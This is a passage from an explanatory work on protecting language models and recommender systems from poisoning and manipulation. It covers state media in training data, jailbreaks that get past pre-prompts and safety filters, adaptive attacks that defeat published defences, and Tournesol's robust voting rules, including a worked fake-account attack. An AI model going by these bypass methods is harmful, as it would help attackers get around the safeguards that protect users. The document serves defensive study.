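The best evidence on training data concerns state media. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues conclude from six studies that governments already influence language models by controlling the media in their countries. They first looked for state-coordinated media in open training collections, then ran pretraining experiments, and finally audited commercial models in 2023 and 2024 and compared countries. NPR reports their finding that models described China's government and leaders more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English. This difference could have other causes, such as how people write under censorship, which is why the pretraining experiments matter.

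State media mostly write for human readers, so this isn't a deliberate attack on the models. But the theorems apply whatever the motive, and the amounts can be large. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a study based on 118 million state media articles, found that such articles make up as much as 17.8% of all web data in Uyghur. If each page counted as one user in the theorem on poisoned averages, poisoners with that share could force an error of more than a fifth of the radius. Pages are not users, but the comparison suggests that the risk is far greater in some languages than in others.

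Developers can at least recognize state media, whereas the theorem assumes poisoners they cannot identify. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed sites sanctioned under EU law, including the Pravda network, and filtered other Russian-language text by topic. They believed they were the first to do this. NewsGuard doubts that blocking sites is enough, because the network keeps adding new ones and the same stories appear elsewhere. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found, for example, that Wikipedia contributors had steadily used Pravda sites as sources, and most developers train on Wikipedia.

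Filtering also does more harm in a language with little web data. A developer who removed all state media from the Uyghur web data could lose nearly a fifth of it. This loss is a measurable example of the EPFL trade-off between accuracy and security.

### "Alchemical fixes"

El-Mhamdi and colleagues call the usual remedies "alchemical fixes", after a conference talk in which the computer scientist Ali Rahimi compared modern machine learning to alchemy because it often worked without anyone understanding why.

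Their main objection is that a model has far too many possible prompts to test. They note that 15% of the searches Google receives each day are new. A small change in wording can also lead to very different results. YouTube searches for "climate change" returned scientific videos, while "climate manipulation" returned mostly unscientific ones. TikTok blocked the hashtag #StoptheSteal after the attack on the US Capitol but missed #StoptheStealing.

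No one can test every possible input to a complicated program, but engineers who understand the program can often divide its inputs into groups that behave alike and test a few from each. Nobody can yet do this reliably for a language model. Random testing can still show that failures are probably rare. If a million prompts drawn at random from ordinary use produce no failure, the true rate is probably below three in a million. At that rate, a service that answers a billion prompts a day could still fail 3,000 times a day. Random testing also doesn't measure the risk from an attacker who chooses their prompts, or from a backdoor whose trigger never occurs in ordinary use.

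Correcting individual faults has the same problem. In 2018 Google changed how its translation service handled gender-neutral pronouns in Turkish, but in 2021 users found a similar fault in Hungarian. After NPR's test, Microsoft's search engine stopped generating AI summaries for the failed queries that NPR had sent the company, but NPR's readers cannot tell how it handles similar questions. El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider automated rewriting of outputs more promising than manual fixes, though hard to extend to every case.

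Developers also put hidden instructions, or pre-prompts, before the user's message to tell the model how to behave. El-Mhamdi and colleagues object that users have bypassed these instructions simply by asking the model to disregard them, and that the model can stop taking them into account in a long conversation. The problem with long conversations is easier to fix, since a developer can keep the instructions and drop older messages instead. Users' requests to disregard the instructions are a more serious problem because the model receives the instructions and the user's message as one stream of text.

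Fine-tuning changes the model itself, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues doubt that it guarantees much, and the 2023 attack on ChatGPT supports them.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues are more hopeful about teaching a model which messages are sensitive. Developers could use such a model to label private passages in a training set, then delete them before training the next model. This is difficult because sensitivity depends on context. A sentence about a minister's illness may be news, while the same sentence about a neighbour is private. They argue that a solution would need a large, secure collection of human judgments, which did not exist.

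### Filters around the model

Companies have since combined several safeguards, so an attack must get past all of them. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 on one such system, in which separate programs check the user's messages and the model's answers for dangerous information about weapons. The system cut the success rate of 10,000 test prompts designed to defeat safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. An early version had refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The improved version refused only 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary traffic than the unprotected model, but it needed about 24% more computing power. In January 2026, Anthropic reported a version that needed less computing power and refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

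These results count against any general claim that making a model much more secure must make it much less useful. They don't contradict the theorems, because the filters come with no guarantee. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because a filter that stops one version of a request will often stop similar ones. Still, Ahmed and colleagues got past Claude's refusals by making 258 attempts, so a persistent attacker can succeed even when the average success rate is low.

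The filters also have an easier task than a defence against leaks or propaganda would. Few people need detailed instructions for making a chemical weapon, so a filter can block the whole subject, but it can't block everything about Ukraine or every sentence with a person's name in it. A program that compares answers with the training text could stop exact recitation, but it would miss a reworded secret.

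Independent tests also show progress but no guarantee of safety. Nasr, Carlini and other researchers reported in October 2025 that they had defeated 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, by adapting their attacks to each one. The developers of most of these defences had originally reported that attacks almost never succeeded. The UK's AI Security Institute tested two models released six months apart for universal jailbreaks on biological weapons, meaning methods that work on nearly all questions about the subject. Its experts needed ten minutes to find one in the earlier model and over seven hours in the later one. They have found one in every system they tested.

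## Voting rules that limit each person's influence

The EPFL group wanted a large, secure collection of human judgments, which developers could use to teach a model what is private, harmful or worth recommending. But anyone with an interest in the outcome can submit false judgments, just as they can publish false web pages. So several members of the group designed voting rules that limit how far any one person can move a result. Tournesol uses versions of these rules to score videos.

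### Few votes, on private scales

A video platform has far more videos than anyone can judge, so most get few votes or none. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) points out that this makes two familiar problems worse. If only a few people score a video, its score depends heavily on whether those people are harsh or generous. And if no honest voter has scored it, a single liar decides its score, even if nearly everyone on the site is honest.

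They want a voting rule to have two properties. The first, Lipschitz resilience, is a cap on influence. A rule is *L*-Lipschitz resilient if, whatever the votes, removing any one voter *n* changes the score of every item *a* by at most *L*:

$$|\text{Vote}_a(\text{all voters}) - \text{Vote}_a(\text{all voters except } n)| \le L .$$

Each voter can shift a score by at most *L*, so *F* liars can shift it by at most *F* × *L*, even on an item that nobody else has scored. If voters have unequal voting rights, each voter's limit is *L* times their voting right.

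A rule that always returns zero would pass this test, so Allouah and colleagues also require sparse unanimity. Suppose all voters agree about the true scores, but each reports only some of them and may multiply all her scores by a positive number and add a constant. The rule must then recover the true scores, up to the same kind of rescaling, if every item has at least $N_0$ votes and any two voters have both scored some pair of items whose true scores differ. The number $N_0$ may depend on the true scores but not on who voted for what.

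### How far one vote moves the result

Neither the mean nor the median is Lipschitz resilient for any *L*. Allouah and colleagues replace them with the quadratically regularized median, or QrMed, which is the number *z* that minimizes

$$\frac{z^2}{2L} + \sum_n |z - x_n| ,$$

where $x_n$ is voter *n*'s score. The rule works like a tug-of-war. Each voter pulls the result towards her own score with a force of 1, however far away that score is, while a spring pulls it back towards zero with a force of *z*/*L*. The result settles where the forces balance. One more voter adds a force of at most 1, and the spring cancels this within a distance of *L*.

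The table shows what happens when a liar adds a vote of 100, with *L* = 0.1.

| Honest votes | Mean | Median | QrMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none → 100 | none → 100 | 0 → 0.1 |
| Three 2s | 2 → 26.5 | 2 → 2 | 0.3 → 0.4 |
| Five 0s and five 2s | 1 → 10 | 1 → 2 | 0 → 0.1 |
| Thirty 2s | 2 → 5.2 | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 |

The median does well when several honest voters agree. It fails when there are no honest votes, which is common. Hoang (2023), in *Secure statistics for collaborative algorithmic governance*, notes that most items on the web never get a review. The median also fails when honest voters split into two equal camps, because one extra vote then moves the result to one camp's side, however far apart the camps are. One extra vote never moves QrMed by more than 0.1. But QrMed turns three honest votes of 2 into a score of 0.3, because three voters can't pull the score any further against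 the spring.

### Why voters need a common scale

The table assumes that everyone means the same thing by a 2, but voters may use different scales. Stretching each voter's scores to run from 0 to 1, and then taking the median for each item, doesn't correct for this when voters score different items.

Suppose five videos, A to E, have true scores of 1, 2, 3, 6 and 11. Three honest voters agree on these scores, but each rates only A, B and one other video.

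| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| Voter 1, normalized | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | – | – |
| Voter 2, normalized | 0 | 0.2 | – | 1 | – |
| Voter 3, normalized | 0 | 0.1 | – | – | 1 |
| Median | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| With a common scale | 0 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 1.33 | 2.67 |

C, D and E tie, although E is far better than C. Adding a thousand more voters of each kind would not break the tie, because everyone who scored C gave it her top score. Allouah and colleagues use a larger example of this kind to prove that a broad class of rules that normalize each voter's scores separately cannot satisfy sparse unanimity, whether they then combine the scores with a mean, a median or QrMed.

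The votes for A and B contain the information needed to break the tie. The gap between these two videos is half of voter 1's range but only a tenth of voter 3's, so voter 3 must have seen a much better video. To use this information, a rule has to set each voter's scale by comparing her with other voters.

### The Mehestan algorithm

Allouah and colleagues named their algorithm Mehestan, after one of the earliest parliaments in Asia. It has four steps:

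1. Normalize each voter's scores to run from 0 to 1.
2. Find a stretch factor for each voter. For every voter who shares a suitable pair of items with her, divide that voter's gap between the two items by her own gap. (If they share several pairs, average the ratios.) Then average over the voters.
3. Find a shift for each voter in the same way, from the average difference between her stretched scores and other people's on the items they share.
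4. Combine the stretched and shifted scores for each item with QrMed.

In the example, voter 1's gap between A and B is 0.5, and the others' gaps are 0.2 and 0.1. Dividing each of the three gaps by hers gives 1, 0.4 and 0.2, and the average, 0.53, is her stretch factor. The factors for voters 2 and 3 are 1.33 and 2.67. Multiplying each voter's scores by their factor gives the last row of the table, where the distances from A are in the correct proportions, 1 to 2 to 5 to 10. No shift is needed because all three voters scored A lowest.

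Because voters are compared with each other, a liar could choose his scores so that the ratios shrink an opponent's scale until she seems almost indifferent between a good video and a bad one. To limit this, steps 2 and 3 compute a QrMed, move any value outside a window around it to the window's edge, and then take the mean. The window widens in proportion to the number of voters. When there are few voters, it is narrow enough to limit the effect of an extreme ratio. Once there are enough voters, it contains every honest ratio, and the result is the ordinary mean. To keep a liar's total influence within *L*, the proof limits it to *L*/7 through the stretch factors, 5*L*/7 through the shifts and *L*/7 through his own vote.

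Mehestan satisfies sparse unanimity with

$$N_0 = \frac{8}{L}\left(\frac{\text{largest gap between true scores}}{\text{smallest gap}}\right)^2 .$$

For the five videos and *L* = 0.1, this is 8,000 votes per video. (The constant should probably be 56 instead of 8, because the algorithm runs each step with *L*/7 but the voter count in the proof is based on *L*.) Halving *L* doubles the number of votes required. Allouah and colleagues leave open whether every rule has this trade-off or only theirs.

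In practice, far fewer votes than the formula requires can be enough. Allouah and colleagues simulated 150 voters and 300 items, with true scores drawn from a normal distribution. The smallest gap between 300 such scores is so small that the formula would require on the order of a trillion votes per item. Yet Mehestan recovered the scores well once each voter had scored a large enough share of the items, while normalizing each voter's scores separately and then taking the median did not. When voters scored very few items, Mehestan did worse than this simpler method because too few voters could be compared.

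They also added liars who all cast the same random votes on every item. Honest voters scored about 8% of the items, so liars cast half the votes on a typical item once they made up about 7% of voters. Mehestan with *L* = 0.1 held up better than a version without the cap, and was only slightly less accurate without liars.

Tournesol can't rely on the theorem, because most of its users compare too few videos. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the platform's scoring software, describes a modified Mehestan that uses the 100 most active users with sufficient trust as a reference and adjusts everyone else's scale to theirs. This is faster and needs less from ordinary users. However, Allouah and colleagues had warned that methods using a chosen reference group usually lose Lipschitz resilience, because the result can change abruptly when the group changes. Hoang and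 colleagues prove that the final combining step is resilient for any given set of scaled scores, but the proof doesn't cover someone who manages to join the reference group.

### From comparisons to scores

Tournesol's users compare two videos at a time rather than scoring them. They move a slider from −10 to 10 to report which one they would recommend more widely. *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) explains how to turn these comparisons into scores.

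The original Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which resembles the Elo ratings used in chess, covers only wins and losses. If A and B have hidden scores $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, then A wins with probability $e^{\theta_A}/(e^{\theta_A}+e^{\theta_B})$. The generalized model also covers answers such as "A is somewhat better than B". It starts from a chosen distribution of answers for two equally good items. Tournesol's version makes every slider position *r* from −1 to 1 equally likely in that case, with positive values favouring A. If A's score is higher than B's by *x*, the model multiplies the probability of each answer *r* by $e^{rx}$ and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, which shifts probability towards A's end of the slider as *x* grows.

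A user's scores are the ones that minimize

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_a \theta_a^2 + \sum_{(a,b)} \left[\ln\frac{\sinh x_{ab}}{x_{ab}} - r_{ab}\,x_{ab}\right],$$

where $x_{ab} = \theta_a - \theta_b$. The second sum is small when the scores explain the user's answers, and the first keeps the scores close to zero. Tournesol sets α to 0.02.

Suppose a user has made only one comparison and put the slider halfway towards A, so *r* = 0.5. A and B then get opposite scores, and the formula is smallest where

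$$0.01\,x + \coth x - \frac{1}{x} = 0.5 ,$$

which gives *x* ≈ 1.71. So A scores 0.86 and B scores −0.86.

One comparison is weak evidence. To measure the uncertainty, Hoang and colleagues ask how far A's score could move, with B's fixed, before the user's answer became *e* (about 2.7) times less likely. Here A's score could fall by 2.6 or rise by 4.5, so it might be anywhere from −1.8 to 5.4, and A might even be worse than B. If the user had pushed the slider all the way to A, the scores would be 5 and −5, and the upper uncertainty would be infinite, because raising A's score would always make her answer more likely. This measure is a practical choice; Fageot and colleagues left open how to estimate uncertainty.

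In this model, moving a slider towards A can never lower A's score, a property called monotonicity. If the slider has ends, one comparison can also change a user's scores by only a limited amount. With Tournesol's settings, that limit is over 100, which is very loose given that a single extreme comparison actually gives scores of 5 and −5. The protection against liars therefore comes from the later steps.

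Developers also use the Bradley–Terry formula to fine-tune the language models behind chatbots on people's choices between answers, as *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (2025) explains. Those models can score answers that nobody has compared, but they aren't guaranteed to be monotone, so training a model on a judgment that A is better than B might lower its score for A. Tournesol's version is monotone but can't score a video for a user who hasn't compared it. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) proposes a model that is monotone and can score uncompared items when the items' descriptions meet certain conditions.

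### Combining uncertain scores

Tournesol combines its users' scores with a version of QrMed that has *L* = 0.1 and two changes. First, an uncertain vote pulls less. If a user's score is a distance *s* from the current result and her uncertainty on that side is *u*, she pulls with a force of $s/\sqrt{u^2+s^2}$ instead of 1. The user above would pull A's collective score up from zero with a force of about 0.31, ignoring the adjustment to other people's scales.

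Second, the rule uses the 20% quantile instead of the median, so that videos most people like score higher than videos that half love and half detest. People who think a video deserves a lower score therefore have four times as much influence as people who think it deserves a higher one. A fan can raise a score by at most about 0.025, while a critic can lower it by 0.1. The formula printed in the paper has these weights reversed, which would favour divisive videos, but the text makes the aim clear.

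### What a voter can gain by lying

People can still exaggerate when a voting rule caps their influence. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a result closer to what she wants by misreporting her preference. The ordinary median of single numbers is strategyproof. If a voter wants 5 and the median is 3, her vote already counts as one above 3, so claiming to want 100 changes nothing. The same reasoning applies to QrMed when everyone's scale is fixed, because she already has her maximum influence on the result.

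Tournesol loses this property because it gives uncertain votes less weight. If the user in the example moves the slider all the way to A instead of halfway, her score for A rises from 0.86 to 5 and her pull roughly doubles, from 0.31 to 0.62. The cap still applies, and if she exaggerates every comparison, the scaling step may undo much of the effect. Allouah and colleagues leave the question of whether Mehestan is strategyproof to future research.

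People who vote on several numbers at once can gain from lying in other ways. In *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021) study the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the votes and a common defence in distributed training. They measure a voter's gain by dividing the result's distance from her ideal when she is honest by its distance when she lies as well as possible. In a simple example with three voters, this ratio is nearly 1.15. They prove that in two or more dimensions, the ratio has no upper limit across all possible votes.

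*Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) shows that a voter cannot shift the geometric median by exaggerating, that is, by moving her vote straight away from it. A dishonest vote changes the result only if it pulls in a different direction from an honest one.

With many voters, whose votes come independently from a smooth distribution in at least five dimensions, there is a limit. Let *H* be the matrix that describes how steeply the average distance to the votes curves upwards around the geometric median. The ratio is then almost certainly no more than slightly above

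$$\max_{v \ne 0} \frac{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert Hv\rVert}{v^{\top}Hv} .$$

If the curvature is the same in every direction, this equals 1 and a voter gains nothing by lying. If the curvature is four times as great in one direction as in another, the limit is between 1.25 and 4. It grows when votes spread mainly along one line, as they do on a polarized question.

A high ratio matters less than it seems. One voter among many can barely move the result, so lying can bring it many times closer to her ideal only if it was already very close. The proof that the ratio has no general limit also requires her ideal to be in a very precise place. El-Mhamdi and colleagues worry more about what happens when everyone lies. The best lie moves a vote towards the line along which others already disagree, which makes the votes more polarized and gives the next voter more to gain by lying. In the end, the result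 could depend only on the most divisive question. They suggest weakening voters' pull along polarized directions, but nobody yet knows how to calculate the right correction in general.

Tournesol scores each video separately, so this theorem doesn't describe it directly.

### Who pays for the cap

Lipschitz resilience limits every voter's influence, because the rule doesn't distinguish honest voters from liars. A doctor who alone notices that a video gives dangerous advice can move its score no more than a troll can. With QrMed and *L* = 0.1, three doctors together can move it by up to 0.3.

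The cap also favours videos that many people have scored. Suppose five people each give an excellent video a score of 2, and thirty people each give a decent one a score of 1. QrMed scores the excellent video 0.5 and the decent one 1, so it ranks them in the wrong order. The excellent video would need 20 votes to get its full score of 2. When a video has plenty of votes, a majority can completely outvote a minority, as with any median. If 60 people want 1 and 40 want 5, the result is 1, however strongly the 40 feel.

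Tournesol gives videos a default score of zero. Its users mostly compare videos they consider good, so if zero meant an average compared video, a video nobody had compared would rank alongside good ones. Hoang and colleagues therefore shift the scale so that about 15% of the compared videos fall below zero. The shift is a guess about the quality of videos nobody has compared, and it affects every score based on a few votes.

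A larger *L* would reduce these biases but give liars more influence. In simulations by Hoang and colleagues, a larger *L* gave more accurate scores when most users were trustworthy, while a small *L* kept the scores positively correlated with the truth under heavier attack. A platform has to choose *L* without knowing how many of its users are lying.

### The same trade-off in fewer dimensions

Hoang's 2023 slides include the heading "Heterogeneity and large models are security killers" shortly before they introduce Tournesol. Honest people still disagree under the voting rules, but the rules avoid the large model because each video's result is a single number. The distance between two honest opinions therefore doesn't grow with the square root of the number of parameters, as it can in a model with a trillion parameters.

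The lower bound on error in poisoned averages still applies, even to single numbers, so no rule, including QrMed, can avoid some error. QrMed adds more error when there are few votes, but it puts a known limit on how much each voter can change the result.

The limit is useful only if the platform knows who its voters are. With *L* = 0.1, someone with 20 fake accounts could raise an unseen video from 0 to 2 under plain QrMed. Tournesol therefore bases each account's voting rights on how much it trusts that account. Chatbot developers rarely know who wrote a web page, so they usually can't limit each person's influence this way.

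Protecting voters' privacy as well would make high dimension a problem again. Allouah and colleagues propose adding random noise of size *L*/ε to every score and claim that this makes the whole list ε-differentially private. But Lipschitz resilience limits only how far each score moves, and one voter might move all of them. For 300 videos, the guarantee for the whole list could be as weak as 300ε, and bringing it back to ε would take up to 300 times as much noise. Tournesol doesn't offer differential privacy for the scores it displays.

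There may also be an impossibility result for voting. In early slides on *Robust Sparse Voting*, Allouah and colleagues promised a rule that would recover the preferences of an honest majority, but the published theorem covers only the case in which all voters agree. The researchers now conjecture that no Lipschitz-resilient rule can always recover what a majority of active voters agree on. If they are right, a platform that caps everyone's influence will sometimes fail to find a view that most of its active voters share.

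## The Tournesol platform in use

The group put its voting rules into public use on Tournesol (French for "sunflower"). The site opened in 2021, so there is now some evidence on how many people take part and what has happened to their judgments.

### Origins and aims

According to VentureBeat's *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations*, the platform grew out of five years of discussions at EPFL about the safety and ethics of large-scale algorithms. Hoang, who also makes science videos for YouTube, was worried about its recommendation algorithm and organized troll campaigns. He and a few friends spent a year building the site in their spare time. In April 2021 they founded the non-profit Tournesol Association to support it.

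*Tournesol*, a white paper on the project by Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021), starts from the premise that nobody should trust an algorithm trained on uncontrolled data. The impossibility paper, which three of them also co-wrote, has the same premise. Hoang and colleagues wanted to build the large, secure collection of human judgments described as necessary in both papers, and to use it first to recommend videos. In the long run, they hoped it would help build language models that reliably produce beneficial text.

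The project also had a political aim. Societies used to rely on journalists, teachers and health officials to decide which messages to spread. Platforms had taken over much of this work, making billions of decisions that no editor could review. Tournesol was meant to let people make such judgments at that scale by training software on a modest number of their comparisons.

Good data may be necessary for a safe algorithm, but it isn't sufficient. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how best to use the scores for alignment. One difficulty is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one once people or programs optimize for it.

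### What contributors do

A contributor uses the slider described in the previous section to compare two YouTube videos she has watched. She can then compare them on nine optional criteria, such as "reliable and not misleading", "important and actionable", "layman-friendly" and "entertaining and relaxing". She can also say how confident she is about each answer.

The designers preferred comparisons over star ratings because some reviewers are stricter than others, but comparisons don't remove this problem entirely. In the 2021 data, one contributor kept the slider near the middle while another, who had rated similar videos, pushed it towards the ends.

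Contributors can keep their judgments private or make them public, in which case anyone can download them. The site also records how long people take to answer and how they move the slider. The researchers hoped to use this data to distinguish snap reactions from considered judgments, which they call "volitions", meaning what people would, on reflection, want to prefer.

VentureBeat reports that contributors can't see others' votes while comparing videos. This matters because research on Reddit-style voting has found that a single early upvote can attract many more. But Tournesol's browser extension shows a video's collective score on its YouTube page, so contributors who use the extension may already know what others think of the video.

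### One comparison, six steps

The software that computes the scores has changed since 2021. *Tournesol* (2022), a technical paper with the same short title as the white paper, describes a newer version. The group revised that paper in 2024 and renamed it *Solidago*, which is also the name of the open-source software. The software has six modules. Suppose Léa, who has an EPFL email address, compares video A with video B and moves the slider halfway towards A.

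1. **Trust.** The software gives Léa a trust score between 0 and 1. Her EPFL address is worth 0.8.
2. **Voting rights.** It decides how much her opinion counts for each video. If nobody else has scored A or B, she gets a full voting right of 1 on both.
3. **Preferences.** It turns her comparison into scores of 0.86 for A and −0.86 for B, both very uncertain.
4. **Common scale.** It stretches and shifts her scores to make them comparable with other people's. Suppose that this leaves them unchanged.
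5. **Aggregation.** It combines everyone's scores for each video. Léa's uncertain vote raises A from 0 to about 0.008 and lowers B to about −0.03, because critics have four times as much influence as fans.
6. **Display.** It converts each result *x* into $100x/\sqrt{1+x^2}$, which always lies between −100 and 100. A gets about 0.8 and B about −3.

So one moderate opinion hardly changes anything. Steps 3 to 5, explained in the previous section, limit the effect of each unit of voting right. The first two steps determine how many units an attacker can get.

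### Trust and voting rights

Ideally, a platform would have proof of personhood, meaning evidence that each account belongs to a real person who has no other account. One proposal is to hold gatherings at the same time and give each attendee a single token, since nobody can be in two places at once. In 2021, Hoang and colleagues judged that no reliable method worked at scale, so they settled for email addresses and personal vouches.

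The association keeps a list of email domains where it thinks an attacker would struggle to create many accounts. The list includes epfl.ch, who.int and rsf.org (Reporters Without Borders), but not gmail.com. A domain owned by one person doesn't qualify either, because the owner, or anyone who hacked the domain, could create any number of addresses.

An address on the list gives an account *v* a starting trust $P_v$ of 0.8. Other accounts start at 0 but can gain trust if members vouch for them. With Tournesol's settings, the trust of account *v* is

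$$T_v = \min\left(1,\; P_v + 0.8\sum_u \frac{V_{uv}}{5+\sum_w V_{uw}}\,T_u\right),$$

where $V_{uv}$ is 1 if *u* vouches for *v* and 0 otherwise. If Léa vouches for one friend who has a Gmail address, he gets 0.8 × 0.8/6, or about 0.11. If she vouches for ten people, each gets about 0.04. She loses no trust herself. The 5 in the denominator prevents a member who vouches for only one person from passing on nearly all the trust she has to give.

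The factor of 0.8 in front of the sum keeps trust from growing without limit. Vouches pass on at most 80% of the total trust, so the total can't exceed the starting trust plus 80% of itself, which means it is at most five times the starting trust. If a group of accounts includes one EPFL address and nobody outside the group vouches for them, their combined trust can't exceed 4, however many accounts there are and however they vouch for each other.

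Giving untrusted accounts no vote at all would be safer, and in 2021 only verified contributors could influence the collective scores. But this excluded most people who might have wanted to help. The newer rule sets a minimum voting right *m* for each video. Everyone who scores the video gets either her trust or *m*, whichever is larger. The software makes *m* as large as possible, up to 1, provided that

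$$\sum_n \max(0,\, m - T_n) \;\le\; 2 + 0.1\sum_n T_n ,$$

where both sums cover the people who scored that video. The left side is the amount of voting right handed out beyond what trust justifies. The right side is an allowance for this, which grows with the number of trusted people who have scored the video. Private judgments count half as much as public ones.

### An attack by 100 fake accounts

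Suppose an attacker has 100 fake accounts that vouch for each other, and she wants to promote or bury a video nobody else has scored. The table shows the most she could achieve if the software treated all her votes as certain and did not rescale them.

| The 100 accounts | Total trust | Total voting rights | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail addresses, no outside vouches | 0 | 2 | 5 | −20 |
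| Gmail addresses, one trusted accomplice vouches for all | 2.6 | 4.8 | 12 | −43 |
| Addresses on a trusted domain | 100 | 100 | 93 | −99.5 |

If an attacker's 100 fake accounts all use Gmail addresses, they gain nothing by vouching for each other, because they have no trust to pass on. They share an allowance of 2, or 0.02 each, and the total would be the same with two accounts or a million. An accomplice with a trusted address roughly doubles the attacker's influence. But if the attacker gains control of a trusted domain, the defence fails almost completely, so the security of the whole site depends on the people who maintain the list of trusted domains and on the IT departments of the institutions on it.

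The attack can do more damage to a popular video. Suppose 30 people with trusted addresses all love a video and nobody else has scored it. The allowance is 2 + 0.1 × 24, or 4.4, which raises their total voting rights from 24 to 28.4. The displayed score can then reach 58. If 100 fake Gmail accounts give the video a terrible score, the allowance goes to them instead. They then hold only about 15% of the voting rights, but the score falls to 16.

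The score falls so far because critics' votes count four times as much as fans' votes, which makes smear campaigns much more effective than promotion. But adding more fake Gmail accounts wouldn't lower the score any further, though it would on a site that counted every account equally.

An attacker could use fake accounts to take away most of honest newcomers' voting rights without persuading anyone. If 20 people with Gmail addresses had also scored this video, each would have had a voting right of 0.22 before the attack. Once the 100 fake accounts arrive, all 120 share the allowance and each gets about 0.04.

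Proof of personhood would help against fake accounts, but it wouldn't stop someone from paying real people to vote. The cap on each person's influence also applies to paid voters, which at least makes the attack more expensive.

### How much data there is

In September 2024, Hoang and colleagues reported in the *Solidago* paper that over 10,000 users had made 190,000 comparisons covering 35,000 videos. That is an impressive amount of careful work from volunteers, but the data are sparse, averaging about 19 comparisons per user and 11 appearances per video.

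Ratings were distributed very unevenly around these averages. In 2021, a few contributors had supplied most of the ratings, while the majority had supplied very few. The graph of compared videos had a dense centre, with many other videos only loosely connected to it. A video with few connections is harder to place on the same scale as the rest.

Even successful videos have few reviewers. One English-language video had 136 comparisons by 47 contributors when a user-run forum called *Tournesol* recommended it. Its score of 37 ranked it 209th of 11,683 English videos. That score corresponds to about 0.4 before the final conversion, so a single fully trusted critic could in principle lower it to 29. The cap limits each person's influence, but one person can still affect a video's rank when so few have scored it.

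The simulations described in the previous section test whether the software can recover known scores when some users lie. They can't show whether people on Tournesol judge videos well. Testing that would require an independent standard, such as specialists' ratings of a random sample of medical videos, made without seeing the Tournesol scores. Nobody outside the project seems to have published such a test. According to the white paper, most contributors would probably go by the names of the criteria without reading the definitions, and "reliable and not misleading" and "clear and pedagogical" turned out to be somewhat redundant. A clear but false video may therefore get a better reliability score than it deserves.

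The attackers in these simulations are also simple programs. Real propagandists have had little reason to attack a site whose scores influence few viewers, so a lack of attacks so far would be little evidence of how well the defences would work if YouTube used them.

### Who takes part

In 2021, Hoang and colleagues expected young, technology-savvy men to be over-represented among contributors. The *Solidago* paper also acknowledges a suspected bias, but there are no good public figures on contributors' countries or political views.

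Language offers a clue. If the forum's count of English videos dates from around the same time as the *Solidago* figures, only about a third of the videos compared were in English. Many of the rest are probably in French, since Hoang's own YouTube channel is in French and would have been an obvious place to recruit. (The number of videos in a language isn't the number of people who speak it, of course, and French speakers compare English videos too.)

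A voting rule that resists manipulation can still give unrepresentative results if the voters are unrepresentative. Suppose 100 fully trusted contributors score a political video. Ninety share an outlook and give it 1, and the other ten give it −1. Nobody has lied or had more than one vote, but the collective score is 1 even if the wider public is evenly split. If the contributors were split 80 to 20, the score would be 0, because Tournesol's rule gives critics extra weight. The rule therefore gives some protection to a minority with at least a fifth of the voting rights, but very little to a smaller one.

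The security measures probably make participation less representative. A list of trusted domains favours people who work or study at recognized institutions, and members tend to vouch for people they know. Someone with a Gmail address who knows nobody on the site can vote, but her vote counts for less once many people like her score the same video. The software can't easily distinguish an attacker's fake accounts from a neglected social group, which is the problem that the theorem on poisoned averages describes.

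The white paper proposed giving more voting rights to under-represented groups and to experts on subjects such as vaccination. Both changes could improve the scores, but they would also reward people who lie about their background. The association would therefore need to verify sensitive personal details, and Hoang and colleagues had not yet worked out how to use such information without compromising privacy.

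### Looking for agreement across groups

Two better-known systems deal with lopsided participation by looking for agreement between people who usually disagree. X's Community Notes, which began in 2021 when the site was still Twitter, lets users attach corrections to posts. It predicts user *u*'s rating of note *n* as

$$\mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n .$$

Here μ is the average rating, $i_u$ measures how generous the user is, and $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the user and the note on a spectrum of opinion that the software infers from past ratings. A note that only one side likes gets a large $f_n$. Only support that the spectrum can't explain raises $i_n$, which normally has to reach about 0.4 before everyone can see the note. Ninety supporters from one camp would therefore count for much less than they do on Tournesol.

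Isaac Slaughter and colleagues reported in 2025 that further reposts and likes of a post fell by nearly half once a note appeared. The reduction over a post's whole life was much smaller, because most reposting happens before the note appears. Most proposed notes never appear. A patient attacker could also exploit the rule by building up accounts with opposing histories and then having them agree.

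On Polis, a tool for public consultations, people vote on short statements written by other participants. The tool groups people who vote alike and highlights the statements that every group supports. In Taiwan, a 2015 Polis consultation on Uber helped shape the rules the government adopted the next year. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis to ask about 1,000 Americans how a chatbot should behave. They then trained a small language model on the resulting principles. It did as well on language and mathematics as a model trained on Anthropic's own principles, and showed less social bias in their tests.

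That experiment used a panel recruited to reflect the US adult population. This addresses fake accounts and lopsided participation, since outsiders can't join and the organizers can choose a balanced sample. But panels cost money, and 1,000 people can vote on a few hundred principles much more easily than they can watch 35,000 videos.

Neither system guarantees a limit on each person's influence, as Tournesol does, but Tournesol's rule doesn't check whether approval comes from more than one group. Combining the two ideas would be attractive, though a fixed cap is hard to maintain if one user's ratings can change which side the software assigns everyone else to.

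### Use beyond the site

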